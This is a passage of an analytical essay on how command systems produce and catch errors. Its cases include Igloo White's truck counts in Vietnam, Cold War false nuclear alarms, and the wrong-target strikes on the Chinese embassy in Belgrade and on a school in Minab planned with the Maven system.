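The Dowding system centralised information but not all decisions. Group and sector commanders chose which squadrons to send, and the leader in the air decided whether to attack. The system's success is therefore weak evidence for centralising authority as well. Winning the battle is also a crude measure of how many errors the system made, since Fighter Command could have won while sending up many squadrons for nothing.

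### Commanders overhead in Vietnam

American command in Vietnam was highly centralised in some respects and badly divided in others. In the early bombing of North Vietnam, the White House selected targets one by one. Yet *Disunity of Command* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2005) describes how American fighters based in Thailand belonged to one headquarters in Saigon while in the air and to another in the Philippines when they landed.

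The Army's written doctrine favoured delegation. A manual of the period, quoted in a post on RallyPoint (2016), called for "decentralization, and a high degree of individual initiative". Helicopters made it easy to centralise command instead. Van Creveld describes a company commander in a firefight with his battalion, brigade and division commanders circling overhead at increasing heights, all able to call for reports and give advice. An officer answering three superiors by radio has less attention for the enemy, and a superior in the air may mistake a clearing that looks passable for a safe one.

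More reporting can also overwhelm the headquarters that asks for it. McMullen quotes a rule of thumb from the British theorist Jim Storr that the amount of information grows with the square of the number of people involved, while the capacity to process it grows only in proportion to that number. If so, a headquarters that doubles its staff has four times as much to read but only twice as many readers, so each item gets half the attention and an error in a report is more likely to go unnoticed.

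The evidence on command from helicopters is mostly anecdotal. Stories about meddling generals do not show how often an officer overhead saw an ambush the company had missed, or got artillery to it sooner.

### Igloo White

The campaign against North Vietnam's supply trucks produced far more figures, some of them unreliable. From late 1967 the US Air Force ran Operation Igloo White, a network of some 20,000 sensors along the Ho Chi Minh Trail, the roads through Laos by which North Vietnam supplied its war in the South. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Igloo White* (2004) explains how it worked. Aircraft dropped microphones that hung in the trees and spikes that detected vibrations in the ground. Other aircraft circled day and night to relay the signals to a centre at Nakhon Phanom in Thailand, where two IBM computers stored maps of the trail and the position of each sensor. Analysts could work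 out a convoy's speed and direction from the order in which the sensors went off. Strike aircraft might arrive within five minutes and bomb the zone where the trucks were expected to be, often without the crews seeing any trucks.

Computers controlled less of the air war than is popularly believed. Commanders in Saigon used the sensors to supplement their other methods, and an airborne command post controlled the strikes. In early 1968 only about 15% of detections led to an air strike. The AC-130 gunship, the deadliest weapon against trucks, had its own sensors and found most of its targets itself.

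Wind, thunder and frogs could all set off the ground sensors. The North Vietnamese also drove animals up the trail and hung buckets of urine in the trees to fool chemical sensors that detected people. Artificial Bureaucracy's *Kill Chain* (2026), an essay on automated targeting, adds that they played recordings of truck engines, and says the deception worked because nobody could see what the sensors were picking up. That is mostly right, though the relay crews could listen to the microphones. They once recorded a North Vietnamese sergeant sending a soldier up a tree to fetch a sensor's parachute so that the sergeant's girlfriend could make a dress from it. Listening could expose some false alarms, but it could not show how many trucks a strike had destroyed.

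### Counting trucks

The Air Force reported 6,000 trucks destroyed or damaged in the dry season of 1968–69, 10,000 in the next and 20,000 in 1970–71. Few people in Washington believed it. Staff of a Senate subcommittee wrote in April 1971 that the latest total exceeded the number of trucks that the American embassy thought existed in all of North Vietnam. (Artificial Bureaucracy credits this remark to the CIA.)

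Intelligence analysts corrected the claims by counting 75% of the trucks reported destroyed and 25% of those reported damaged, according to the CIA memorandum *North Vietnam's Trucks and the War* (1972). For 1971 the Air Force reported nearly 18,000 destroyed and 7,000 damaged, so the formula gives roughly 0.75 × 18,000 + 0.25 × 7,000 = 15,250 "effective" losses, about 60% of the trucks claimed. Air & Space Forces Magazine describes the formula as discounting 75% of the pilots' claims, a much larger reduction than the memorandum's.

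Even the corrected losses do not fit the CIA's other estimates:

| North Vietnam's trucks, 1965–71 | CIA estimate |
|---|---|
| Fleet in the early years of the war | 10,000–12,000 |
| Imports | 36,400 |
| Effective losses, by the formula | 47,600 |
| Fleet at the start of 1972 | 18,000–23,000 |

If the truck fleet grew from about 11,000 to about 20,500 while 36,400 trucks arrived, it lost about 26,900 (11,000 + 36,400 − 20,500), including trucks that wore out. The ends of the CIA's ranges put total losses between 23,400 and 30,400. If the other figures were right, the formula still overstated losses by a factor of 1.6 to 2, even though it was meant to correct an exaggeration.

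They may not have been. The CIA warned in its memorandum that the import figures could be too low, but imports would have had to be at least about 50 percent higher to close the gap. The agency had made mistakes of that size. CIA's *Article Exemplar 2 from Studies Writers Guide 2025* (2025) reports that in mid-1970 its analysts estimated that 7,100 tons of ammunition and weapons had reached communist forces through the Cambodian port of Sihanoukville. After shipping manifests and other documents came to light, they raised the estimate to more than 21,000 tons.

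The Air Force historian Eduard Mark has partly defended the Air Force's claims about how many trucks it destroyed in Laos. He found that the number roughly matched North Vietnam's truck imports, and concluded that the claims were at least a reasonable basis for discussion. But if losses had matched imports, North Vietnam's fleet would have stayed about the same size, and the CIA thought it had nearly doubled.

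This evidence does not prove that the sensors caused the exaggeration. The CIA memorandum says that the 1971 claims rested mainly on what pilots reported seeing, and the published figures do not separate trucks found by the sensors from the rest. Pilots hunting trucks on their own initiative would have overclaimed too. The CIA also had no doubt that real losses were rising sharply, and gave the gunships much of the credit.

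### Why the mistake lasted

Igloo White's users had trouble discovering their mistakes because they relied on the same sensors for several purposes. Project CHECO (2020), an Air Force history of the war in Laos, records that in the 1970–71 dry season the sensors helped to produce targets and guide strikes, and were also the main source for estimates of enemy traffic. Suppose a line of sensors reports a convoy, aircraft bomb the zone and the sensors fall silent. The analyst in Thailand sees much the same thing on the screen whether the trucks are burning, the trucks have parked under the trees with their engines off, or the bombs have destroyed the sensors or a tape recorder playing truck noise.

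The problem was worse over longer periods. After January 1972 the sensors detected far fewer trucks in southern Laos. The bombing could have been working, or the trucks could have moved to routes that had no sensors, as the North Vietnamese were constantly building new road. That year their tanks travelled the whole length of the trail undetected and appeared in South Vietnam.

Evidence from outside the system did exist. Daytime reconnaissance flights failed to find the wrecks of all those trucks, and airmen joked that a "Great Laotian Truck Eater" was taking them. The CIA and Senate staff repeatedly challenged the system's results, so Artificial Bureaucracy goes too far in claiming that nobody outside the system had the standing to do so. But their doubts did not lead to nightly corrections at Nakhon Phanom.

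The intelligence agencies' formula was also a poor check. It multiplied the Air Force's own numbers by fixed fractions, so the corrected losses would double whenever the claims doubled, whatever had happened on the trail. An earlier CIA memorandum shows how easily the claims could jump. Pilots over Laos had been reporting about half of the trucks they hit as destroyed, but in November 1967 the share rose to nearly 75%. The analysts could not explain the change and suspected that pilots might have begun using a different standard. A count based on imports and the size of the fleet was a better check because it did not depend on the pilots' reports.

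The siege of Khe Sanh, a Marine base near the Laotian border, suggests that the sensors themselves were not the main problem. In early 1968 commanders diverted sensors there from other work, and they tracked the surrounding troops very well, as even the Marines, who had opposed the wider barrier project, acknowledged. The defenders had a small area to watch and soon found out whether an attack was coming, whereas bad estimates on the trail could go uncorrected for years.

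### Choosing the cases

Historians tend to write about command systems that failed spectacularly, so it is hard to learn from their books how often such systems fail. If nine out of ten large operations in the twentieth century had been under tight central control, about nine out of ten disasters would have been too, even if central control made no difference. A fair test would also have to include uneventful days, such as when a controller spotted a false plot and erased it, but few people record those. The two false alarms before Barking Creek are known today largely because the third led to that incident.

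A single case can still disprove a sweeping claim, as the Battle of Britain does for the claim that a centralised system must magnify its errors. It can also establish that a mechanism is real, and the plots from Canewdon show that a command system can raise an alarm over its own aircraft. Comparisons within one force are better for judging how much the form of command matters than comparisons between Moltke and the generals of 1916, because fewer other things differ. The best of these is between Fighter Command in 1939 and in 1940, although by 1940 its staff also had a year's practice and a real enemy to track.

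Even McMullen, who argues strongly for delegation, makes an exception when the higher headquarters knows more than the units below it, and gives a nuclear standoff as one example.

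## Why did false nuclear warnings not lead to war?

McMullen's exception fits nuclear warning well, because nobody in the field can see a missile leave its silo on another continent. In the late Cold War, American satellites and radars sent data to NORAD, the joint US–Canadian air defence command, which analysed it inside a mountain in Colorado. NORAD sent the results to the Pentagon, a backup centre in Maryland and Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles. A Soviet missile would take about thirty minutes to arrive if launched from land and less if launched from a submarine, so the president would have perhaps three to seven minutes to order retaliation.

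*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, by US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), describes how officers sorted frequent false indications through conference calls at three levels. In the eighteen months to June 1980, officers held 3,703 routine calls at the first level and 147 more about possible threats to North America. Four alarms reached the second level, which brought in senior commanders. No alarm had ever reached the third, which included the president.

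One of those four began at 4 a.m. on October 3, 1979, when a radar on the West Coast indicated "with high confidence" that a submarine had fired a missile that would land off Oregon. The radar had picked up an old rocket body falling out of orbit. William Odom, military assistant to the national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski, was on the call and noted in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979) that the duty officer should technically have started a more urgent call to Brzezinski and the defense secretary.

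### An exercise on the live screens

On November 9, 1979, NORAD's screens showed a mass missile attack, including more than 200 missiles from submarines. A test scenario had entered the live warning system, which automatically sent it to other command centres. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) reports that ten fighters took off, and that the president's airborne command post also took off, without the president aboard.

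Defense Secretary Harold Brown's memorandum to President Carter, attached to Odom (1979), in *NORAD False Alarm*, explains that SAC and the Pentagon received some satellite and radar data directly. Within a minute, officials there noticed that the sensors were working normally and had detected nothing, and they dismissed the warning in under six minutes. The check was fully independent because the sensors did not rely on the computer that had gone wrong.

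Accounts differ on how far the alarm escalated. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* (2015) reports that missile crews went on the highest alert and bomber crews boarded their aircraft. Brown told Carter that no nuclear forces had gone to a higher alert. According to a later National Security Archive headline, NORAD concluded after eight minutes that an attack was under way, which also contradicts Brown. Brown had a motive to reassure the president, but his memorandum was secret and admitted several mistakes. Bomber crews certainly boarded their aircraft in a later alarm, so some accounts may have confused the two events.

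Sources give different dates for the best-known story about a false nuclear warning. According to Robert Gates, a former White House official, Odom woke Brzezinski at 3 a.m. to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from calling Carter when Odom called again to say that other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive's 2012 account places the calls in November 1979, while Kimball (2019) places them on June 3, 1980. The 3 a.m. call fits June better, but Gates blamed the false alarm on an exercise tape, which fits November.

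Investigators never fully explained the fault. NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), reported after four months of work that tests could not reproduce the exact failure and that the cause might have been human error, computer error or both.

### A 46-cent chip

The next alarms came from a message that NORAD sent continuously to check that its lines to the other command posts were open. It was a blank attack message, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go. In May 1980 a faulty chip began replacing some of the zeros with 2s at random. On May 28 SAC's screen showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, and nobody raised an alert.

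At about 2:26 a.m. on June 3, SAC's screen showed two submarine-launched missiles, and eighteen seconds later it showed 200. SAC telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch. The SAC duty officer had instructions to alert the bombers on any indication of attack, and within two minutes of the first display had ordered crews to board and start their engines. The screen cleared and the crews shut down their engines, but then the screen showed 2,020 land-based missiles. Twelve minutes into the alarm, the Pentagon's screen also showed 200 missiles. The duty officer there eventually convened a second-level call, which led Pacific Command to launch its airborne command post. SAC ended its alert after 33 minutes.

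NORAD's own screens never showed the false warnings. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), another memorandum from Brown to Carter, explains that these screens received their data by a different route. This made NORAD a good check on the false numbers but also left it unable to see what it was sending to everyone else.

Hart and Goldwater found that every command post recognised the data as false within minutes. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no sensible pattern, and different posts were seeing different attacks. In *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023), Pavel Podvig, an expert on Russian nuclear forces, reconstructs the night from declassified records and asks why the incident still lasted half an hour. He notes that NORAD gave an all-clear about three minutes in and called the data false again twelve minutes later, yet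 the Pentagon moved up to the second-level call nine minutes after that. Hart and Goldwater say the duty officer did this to make sure everyone knew there was no threat, an explanation Podvig finds "way too generous".

The false warning recurred on June 6. A NORAD talking paper, *3/6 June False Indications*, records that the command had installed software to trap the error and had returned its computers to their June 3 configuration so that engineers could reproduce the fault and find it. The fault reappeared, but the software failed to trap it, and SAC's crews started their engines a second time.

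### Five missiles

Shortly after midnight on September 26, 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported an American missile launch, then four more. The system rated the first report as highly reliable. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, who was in charge of the bunker that checked such warnings, told his superiors that the alarm was false.

Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) suggest in *False alarm, nuclear danger* that sunlight reflected off high clouds looked like the hot exhaust of missiles. The satellite watched the missile fields of Montana at a grazing angle, and near the autumn equinox the sun, the fields and the satellite could line up so that the clouds reflected sunlight towards it. This explanation is an inference, but it fits with the Soviet Union apparently assigning another satellite the following year to watch the same fields from a different angle.

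The satellites were valuable because they gave about thirty minutes' warning, compared with fifteen from ground radars, which could detect warheads only once they rose above the horizon. But for up to fifteen minutes after a satellite alarm, radar could neither confirm nor refute it.

Petrov doubted the warning because he guessed that the United States would not start a war with five missiles. He was also suspicious because radar had not confirmed the launches and he knew the system had flaws. *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2001) quotes him describing "a funny feeling in my gut". He made his decision in less than five minutes. Petrov's doubt was somewhat fragile, because a larger bank of clouds might have caused the system to report fifty launches instead of five.

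Sources disagree about how much depended on Petrov. In the popular account, he alone prevented a nuclear war. Podvig, who had called the incident "all but disastrous" in the 2000 article, now disagrees. "Nobody would've pressed the button," Podvig told Korducki (2025), in *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon*. The alert had already gone automatically to higher headquarters, several layers of command stood above Petrov, and Soviet procedure was to wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil before firing. Chatham House, a British research institute, takes the intermediate view that Petrov defused a situation that could have led to a preliminary command, which would have made the system ready to transmit a launch order.

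Podvig argues persuasively from Soviet procedure that Petrov was not the only safeguard against a launch. But a preliminary command might still have been dangerous in the autumn of 1983, when Soviet leaders feared a surprise attack. If American intelligence had noticed Soviet forces preparing, it could have concluded that they were about to attack.

### A rocket to study the northern lights

On January 25, 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a large research rocket from northern Norway. They had notified more than thirty countries, including Russia, but the notice never reached the Russian radar crews. To the radar operators, the rocket looked like a Trident missile launched from an American submarine. A single missile exploding at high altitude could have blinded Russian radars before a larger attack, so the small number was less reassuring than it had been to Petrov.

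Russia Matters' *The Rocket Launch That Didn't Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (2020) gives conflicting accounts of the incident. Peter Pry, a former CIA official, called it the most dangerous moment of the missile age and said President Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was open for a real decision. Nikolai Sokov, a former Russian diplomat, agreed that the alert reached the briefcase but said it reportedly never reached the launch crews. Podvig doubts that the alert reached Yeltsin that day, finds it plausible that officials staged the briefcase scene the next day, and rates the danger at three out of ten.

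Although organisations often hide near misses, Yeltsin and the forces that ran the warning system had reasons to make this one sound serious. The war in Chechnya was damaging Russia's military reputation when Yeltsin announced that he had used his nuclear briefcase, and the warning forces were resisting a takeover by another service.

In most accounts the alarm ended within minutes, though a Russian newspaper reported in 2020 that people who were present remembered it lasting about half an hour. Officers at the radar station said the rocket's course took it towards Spitsbergen, away from Russia. They needed only more data from the same radar and enough time to collect it.

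### What stopped the alarms

| Alarm | Where the fault lay | Judged false after | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1979 | NORAD's computers | Under 6 minutes | Independent sensors |
| June 3, 1980 | The link from NORAD to other posts | Minutes, though the alert lasted 33 | Independent sensors and inconsistent displays |
| September 1983 | The satellite system itself | Under 5 minutes | A person's doubt |
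| January 1995 | A notice that went astray | Minutes, in most accounts | Further tracking |

The sensors were a good check on computer and communications faults. They helped less in 1983, when the fault was in a sensor and the second kind of sensor had not had time to provide data.

Defense Secretary Brown took the first of these alarms as evidence that the system worked, telling Carter in 1979 that it "corrects errors before they cascade in a dangerous way". Hart and Goldwater reached a similar conclusion about the events of 1980, saying that the machines had gone wrong but people had prevented any irrevocable step. They also defended the order to start the bombers' engines, which was easy to reverse and would have saved aircraft in a real attack.

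Sagan read such cases differently. *The Limits of Safety* describes two older ones from the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. In one, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it and set off a sabotage alarm. Faulty wiring at Volk Field in Wisconsin turned the alarm into an order for nuclear-armed fighters to take off, and an officer drove onto the runway, flashing the car's lights, to stop them. In the other, operators at a radar station in New Jersey told NORAD that a missile from Cuba was about to hit Florida. They had been running a test tape of such an attack when a satellite came over the horizon, and the mistake became clear when nothing exploded.

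These cases support Sagan's claim that safeguards can cause accidents, as does the June 1980 alarm, which came from a test of the communications lines. They also support the claim that organisations learn poorly. The 1962 radar alarm and the 1979 alarm both came from attack simulations run on live equipment. After the 1979 alarm, NORAD decided to build a separate test centre, which cost $16 million according to GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981). It did not open until September 1980, so engineers looking for the faulty chip in June still had to work on the live system.

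Sagan also argued that the same errors could have ended worse if, for instance, they had coincided with a Soviet missile test. This was a realistic worry, because on March 15, 1980, less than three months before the chip failed, a Soviet submarine exercise included four missile launches, one of which briefly seemed to threaten the United States. In June the command posts judged the warning false because the sensors detected no missiles, but the sensors would have detected real ones if the two events had coincided.

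Each side could also have reacted to the other's precautions. After the 1980 alarms, reporters asked the Pentagon whether Soviet warning crews might see an American alert and begin one of their own. An official could say only "I hope they have as secure a system as we do". Such a reaction would have repeated the loop at Barking Creek, with real bombers in place of false plots. Brezhnev had written to Carter after the 1979 alarm that it was "fraught with a tremendous danger". Odom, in *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*, dismissed the letter as the start of a propaganda campaign, which it may have been, but the danger was also real.

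Separate sensors were a strong defence, as the system's defenders say, and NORAD did improve the system. It gave its staff a screen showing their outgoing messages and removed the missile counts from the line test. SAC told its duty officers to compare NORAD's data with the direct feeds, under most conditions, before alerting the bombers. But in June 1980, after three alarms in two weeks, Defense Secretary Brown wrote that they "weaken further my confidence in the computer system".

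### How much does a clean record prove?

No false alarm has led to nuclear war, but the four serious alarms in the table are too few to show that the risk was low. Suppose each serious alarm has the same independent chance p of leading to war. The chance that n alarms all pass without war is then (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest p that the record does not rule out at 95% confidence. For four alarms, that is 1 − 0.05^(1/4), or 53%.

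Nobody believes that the risk was that high, and including the 147 possible threats of 1979–80 lowers the limit to 2%. But most of those were probably easy to dismiss, so they are weak evidence of what would happen after a more convincing false warning.

Counting years instead avoids deciding which alarms were serious. In 1960, an American radar in Greenland mistook echoes from the moon for a missile attack. There has been no accidental nuclear war in the 66 years since, which puts the upper limit on the risk at about 4.4% a year. At that rate, the chance of a war within fifty years would be 90%. If the true risk were 1% a year, there would still have been a 52% chance of no accidental war in those 66 years.

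The record also has gaps. The public did not learn of the alarm of May 28, 1980, until 2012, and Soviet records are much thinner. A large nuclear war might also have left few people to study the record, so those who do study it would tend to find no such war, whatever the risk had been. These upper limits are not estimates, and the evidence about separate sensors is a good reason to think the true risk was lower, but we cannot tell from the record how much lower.

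### Automatic retaliation and AI

In the 1980s the Soviet Union developed Perimeter, a system that came closer than any of these warning systems to automating a nuclear strike. Its designers feared that an American attack would kill the leadership before it could order retaliation. According to the National Security Archive, Perimeter required conditions such as nuclear explosions and a loss of contact with leaders before a few people in a deep bunker could launch command rockets. These rockets would transmit firing orders to missiles in their silos.

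Bruce Blair, an American expert on nuclear command, was uneasy that Perimeter left so much to automation and so few people. The system had one safety advantage, because leaders who trust that retaliation will follow have less reason to fire on an unconfirmed warning. A faulty chip or a sunlit cloud would not have met its conditions, since neither causes explosions. An accidental detonation together with a communications failure might have come closer to meeting them.

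Governments have since promised to keep people in control. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. US Strategic Command, SAC's successor, told Congress in 2025 that it would use AI to speed up human decisions but keep the AI subordinate to people. Late that year the UN General Assembly adopted a non-binding resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command. Governments disclose little about what AI, if any, their warning systems already use.

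A promise to keep people in control of the final decision would not have prevented any of the alarms described here, since people controlled that decision every time. The errors were in the information they received. Podvig points out that in 1980 SAC's officers had sensor data showing no attack, but still gave great weight to a screen of random numbers. If the screen had shown a sophisticated AI model's assessment, a call to NORAD might not have settled the matter, because NORAD might not have known how the model reached that assessment.

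Better software could also prevent some false alarms. NORAD's repairs in 1980 included programs that checked each outgoing message against the data behind it, and a modern system could run many more such checks. A model could also learn to recognise sunlight on clouds, though it would have few examples of an alignment as rare as the one in 1983. It would still be safer for duty officers to receive satellite and radar data separately from the model's summary, as SAC's officers did in 1980.

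## How did one wrong target record pass several reviews?

In the false nuclear alarms of 1979 and 1980, officers could check a suspicious screen against independent sensors. People who plan an air strike on a building have less to check against, because most of them know the building only from its target record and the images that come with it. American forces have twice hit the wrong building with accurate weapons after several reviews. They struck the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999 and a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, on February 28, 2026. Analysts prepared the Belgrade strike largely by hand, while the Minab strike came on the opening day of a war that the US military planned with Maven.

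### An address without coordinates

In the spring of 1999 NATO was bombing Yugoslavia over Kosovo, and its commander, General Wesley Clark, wanted 2,000 targets. The CIA nominated only one target during the war, a Yugoslav arms agency called the Federal Directorate of Supply and Procurement. Kevin Baker, who writes Artificial Bureaucracy, retells the story from Jon Lindsay's book *Information Technology and Military Power*. Lindsay served in the war as a Navy intelligence officer.

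Analysts had the arms agency's street address but not its coordinates, so they estimated its position from three outdated maps. An estimate like this can be badly wrong and still look exact. Suppose an analyst knows that numbers 10 and 50 on a street are 800 metres apart, and places number 30 halfway between them. The analyst can give that position to the nearest metre, but if the low numbers are crowded into the first block, number 30 may be 300 metres from the estimated position.

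In Belgrade the estimate was 440 metres off and pointed to the Chinese embassy, which had recently moved there. The State Department knew about the move, but the military's facilities database did not include it. A planner who searched the database for embassies near the target would have found none. The bombs killed three Chinese journalists.

It took both mistakes to hit the embassy. The bombs would have fallen on the arms agency if the coordinates had been right, and somebody would probably have noticed an embassy at the aim point if the database had been up to date. George Tenet, then head of the CIA, told a congressional committee in 1999 that database maintenance was "one of the basic elements of our intelligence effort" but had suffered because staff were spread thin. The New York Times (2026), which quotes this testimony, also blames poor tradecraft. Tenet's explanation accounts for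 the outdated database better than for the wrong coordinates, since a larger staff could have made the same bad estimate from the same maps.

### Circular reporting

Each review of the target relied on the one before. Lindsay calls this circular reporting. One office reaches a conclusion, a second cites it and a third cites both, so the file contains three documents that rest on one piece of evidence. Lindsay writes that the documents "created the illusion of multiple validations". Each approval also gave the next reviewer more reason to trust the file. By the end, the PowerPoint slide for the arms agency looked as well vetted as the slides for hundreds of targets that NATO had struck without incident.

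Military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site, according to The New York Times. This was natural, since the CIA had proposed the target, but it meant that nobody checked whether the arms agency was at those coordinates. The most useful check would have been easy, because anyone who had visited the new embassy could have pointed to it on a map.

One intelligence analyst did have doubts and telephoned headquarters on the night of the strike to express them. Someone there asked specifically about collateral damage (harm to people and property around a target), and the analyst could not articulate a concern. The strike went ahead. I suspect the question made the doubts harder to express, because someone who thinks the building may be the wrong target doesn't necessarily have a concern about damage around it.

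A sailor on a carrier's flight deck can stop operations without persuading anyone, but the analyst had to win an argument first. An air force with 2,000 targets cannot cancel every strike that makes somebody uneasy, but it can usually delay a strike on an office building while somebody checks.

In a journal entry at the time of the Belgrade strike, Lindsay called it "an immense error, perfectly packaged". Lindsay later studied special operations targeting in Iraq and found that targets became harder to question as their folders grew thicker. Staff had more procedures for building a case against a target than for checking it.

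### What Maven does

The Maven Smart System lets users find a target, choose a weapon and check the result on one screen, work that used to take eight or nine systems. By 2024, US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, had connected its version to 179 data sources, according to CSIS.

The process usually starts with computer-vision models, which search drone and satellite images and draw a yellow box around anything that looks like a target. A user can turn a point on the map into a formal detection with three clicks. Artificial Bureaucracy compares the next screen to a project-management board, where targets move from left to right through a column for each stage. An algorithm ranks the available aircraft and weapons by factors such as distance, fuel and time to strike. An officer chooses from the ranked options, and the plan goes to a superior for approval or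 straight to execution, depending on who is using the system. Since late 2024, a language model, at first Anthropic's Claude, has also summarised documents and answered users' questions.

In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a targeting cell of about 20 soldiers matched the performance of one with more than 2,000 people in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Baker reports a later goal of 1,000 targeting decisions an hour. If 20 people shared that work equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision.

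A naval base that the United States has known about for decades reaches Maven by another route, through a database kept by the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA). The database holds thousands of potential targets, each with its own number and an agency responsible for keeping it current, as The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* explains. It dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. If the database lists a school as a naval building, Maven can rank it, match it to a missile and pass it on for approval without anyone noticing the error, unless the process includes a step that compares old entries with new images.

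### From naval base to school

The school building in Minab once belonged to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the Iranian force that reports to the supreme leader. Satellite images show fairly precisely when that changed. The Washington Post found that the building had been walled off since 2015 and had separate entrances by early 2016. The New York Times noted that the watchtowers were gone, a sports field had appeared on the asphalt and the walls were now blue and pink. The school also had a website.

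The later part of the story rests mainly on officials who spoke to reporters without giving their names:

| When | What happened | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | The building stands inside the naval compound | Satellite images |
| 2015–16 | A wall and separate entrances divide it from the base | Satellite images |
| 2017 | A play area is visible on Google Earth | Satellite images |
| 2019 | An analyst notes the changes in a tool with no link to the target database | Unnamed officials |
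| After 2019 | Reviewers look at the site several times and leave the record as it is | Unnamed officials |
| Before the war | Commanders bypass warnings that target data is old | Unnamed officials |
| February 28, 2026 | Cruise missiles hit the school | Images, witnesses and a UN inquiry |

If the reports are right, the 2019 note was the best chance to prevent the strike. An analyst had recorded that the site had changed, but the people who developed targets used a different system. Senator Tim Kaine complained to the defense secretary that the school "continued to be revalidated" after the note. Kaine (2026) asked what formal procedure analysts have for raising such a concern, and what happens to a target after they do.

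*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) suggests that reviewers who did not compare newer images with older ones had little cause to doubt the target record. A walled building beside a naval base looks like part of the base to somebody who has just read that it is. The age of the images does not explain the mistake. According to The Decoder, the US military used seven-year-old imagery, which would date it to about 2019. By then the wall, the entrances and the play area had been there for at least two years.

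The earlier reviews seem to have failed in the same way as those in 1999, because the reviewers consulted the same record they were meant to check. Haste does not explain the earlier failures either, since most of those reviews presumably took place long before the war.

The underlying errors differed, though. In Belgrade, planners had chosen the building they wanted but got its position wrong, so better maps would have saved the embassy. They would not have saved the school in Minab, where the position was right but the description was out of date, as in the earlier example of a barracks that had become a clinic. (The Minab compound also contains a real clinic, which new walls separated from the other buildings in 2022.)

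It is unclear which office should have corrected the record. One person familiar with the process told The Washington Post that it was probably either the DIA or Central Command's intelligence staff. The DIA had concentrated on Iran's missiles, and on China and North Korea, rather than on Iran's navy. Then President Trump made the navy a top target, and records that few people had needed for years were urgently needed.

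### The strike and the dead

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on the morning of February 28, and staff at the school telephoned parents to collect their children. The provincial governor said the missiles hit at about 10:45 a.m., roughly an hour into the attack. A father told The Washington Post he remembered arriving at 11:20 and waiting at the front door, where a teacher was still calling other parents, when the first explosion came. His two sons, aged seven and eight, died.

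Estimates of the death toll range from 157 to 182. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults killed. Iranian officials have generally said more than 175, and a separate UN communication in July cited information that at least 168 people had died. The UN mission's count is probably the safest minimum because it is the lowest and comes from a formal inquiry.

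Even the lowest figure would make this one of the worst mistakes in recent American military history. A group of senators called it the US military's largest civilian casualty incident since 1991, when American bombs killed more than 400 civilians in an Iraqi shelter (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*).

### What the government has admitted

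The evidence that an American missile hit the school is strong, although the US government has not formally accepted responsibility. Eight munitions experts told The Washington Post that a video appeared to show a Tomahawk cruise missile striking a building near the school, and the United States is the only country in the war that uses Tomahawks. The UN mission attributed the attack to the United States and found reasonable grounds to believe that it was a war crime. American officials insist that they never target civilians.

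President Trump first blamed Iran and said in June, "I don't think it was us." In July he said that old intelligence or an American mistake might have been the cause. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, told Congress in May that the inquiry was complex because the school was on an active cruise missile base. But the satellite images show a wall between the school and the base, and legal experts say a school does not become a lawful target by being next to one.

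The Pentagon has been slow to publish its findings on the strike. An early internal assessment found the United States at fault, and in March the military opened a formal investigation (Michigan Public, 2026). An officer from outside Central Command led it and submitted findings in April. In October, Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to delay publication until after the midterm elections. The elections took place on November 3, but by early December there was no sign that the Pentagon had published the report.

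The DIA normally also carries out a detailed review of a notable strike, using all the available images and intelligence. As of early July nobody had ordered one, CNN's Cohen reported in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. An American official told Cohen that the independent investigation was meant to replace the DIA review. Cohen's other sources said leaders feared another embarrassment like the one in 2025, when a DIA review contradicted the president's claim to have "obliterated" Iran's nuclear sites. The agency's director later lost the job. Sagan found the same obstacle to learning in the nuclear forces.

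The delay matters for safety as well as accountability. Cohen reports that Central Command restricted the investigators' interview findings to a handful of officers, even though other commanders were still choosing targets in Iran and could have used them.

With no official report, most of what people believe about the causes comes from a few investigations by large news organisations. Other outlets repeated their findings, and politicians then cited the coverage. Kaine's letter, for example, cites "public reporting" for the 2019 warning. Counting the letter as further confirmation that the warning existed would repeat the mistake of the reviewers in the Belgrade case, who treated a repeated claim as independent evidence.

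### Warnings, and a warning that never came

Three sources told CNN that, in the last weeks before the war, the Pentagon's target-development platform repeatedly warned that intelligence on possible Iranian targets was years old and needed rechecking. Senior commanders bypassed the warnings, and two of the sources said they did so for "expediency", to have targets ready in time. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that analysts had not been able to update everything before the strikes began.

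Commanders could easily persuade themselves to discount old-data warnings. Suppose 10 of 1,000 target records are wrong, and the system attaches a warning to those 10 and to 490 sound ones. Only 2% of the warnings are then on wrong records, so an officer who looks at any one of them can reasonably think the target is probably fine. But an officer who approves all 500 will still hit ten wrong buildings. The analyst's note from 2019 would have been much harder to dismiss, because it was about this specific site.

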